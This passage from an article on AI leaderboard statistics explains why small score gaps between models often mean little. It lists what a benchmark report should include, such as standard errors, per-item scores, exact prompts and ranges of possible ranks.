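In 27 of the subjects, the scores hardly separated the models. One was virology, where experts had found many faulty questions. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) found the same for abstract algebra. It also combined the ranges from 47 subjects to predict a model's rank on ten others, which is closer to what someone with a new task wants to know.

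A statistically significant gap may still be too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini repeated their tests, counting one model as better only if it was clearly more than two points ahead. The ranges then overlapped even with 570,000 observations.

### What a report should include

A reader can judge a gap only if the report gives more than a table of averages. HELM Long Context already provides the number of items, the score on each dataset and all the responses. A full report would include:

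- The standard error of every score, with the number of items and of independent groups, such as passages or novels.
- Each model's score on every item, or at least the difference between each pair of leading models with its paired standard error.
- The exact prompts, the method of reading off answers and the number of attempts per item, along with the ranking under a second reasonable prompt.
- The gap between the leading models on each dataset, so that readers can see whether it comes from only one or two of them.
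- A range of possible places for each model, corrected for the number of comparisons.
- The smallest gap that would matter in practice, chosen before the test.
- Whether the claim is about these items, new items from the same datasets or new datasets.
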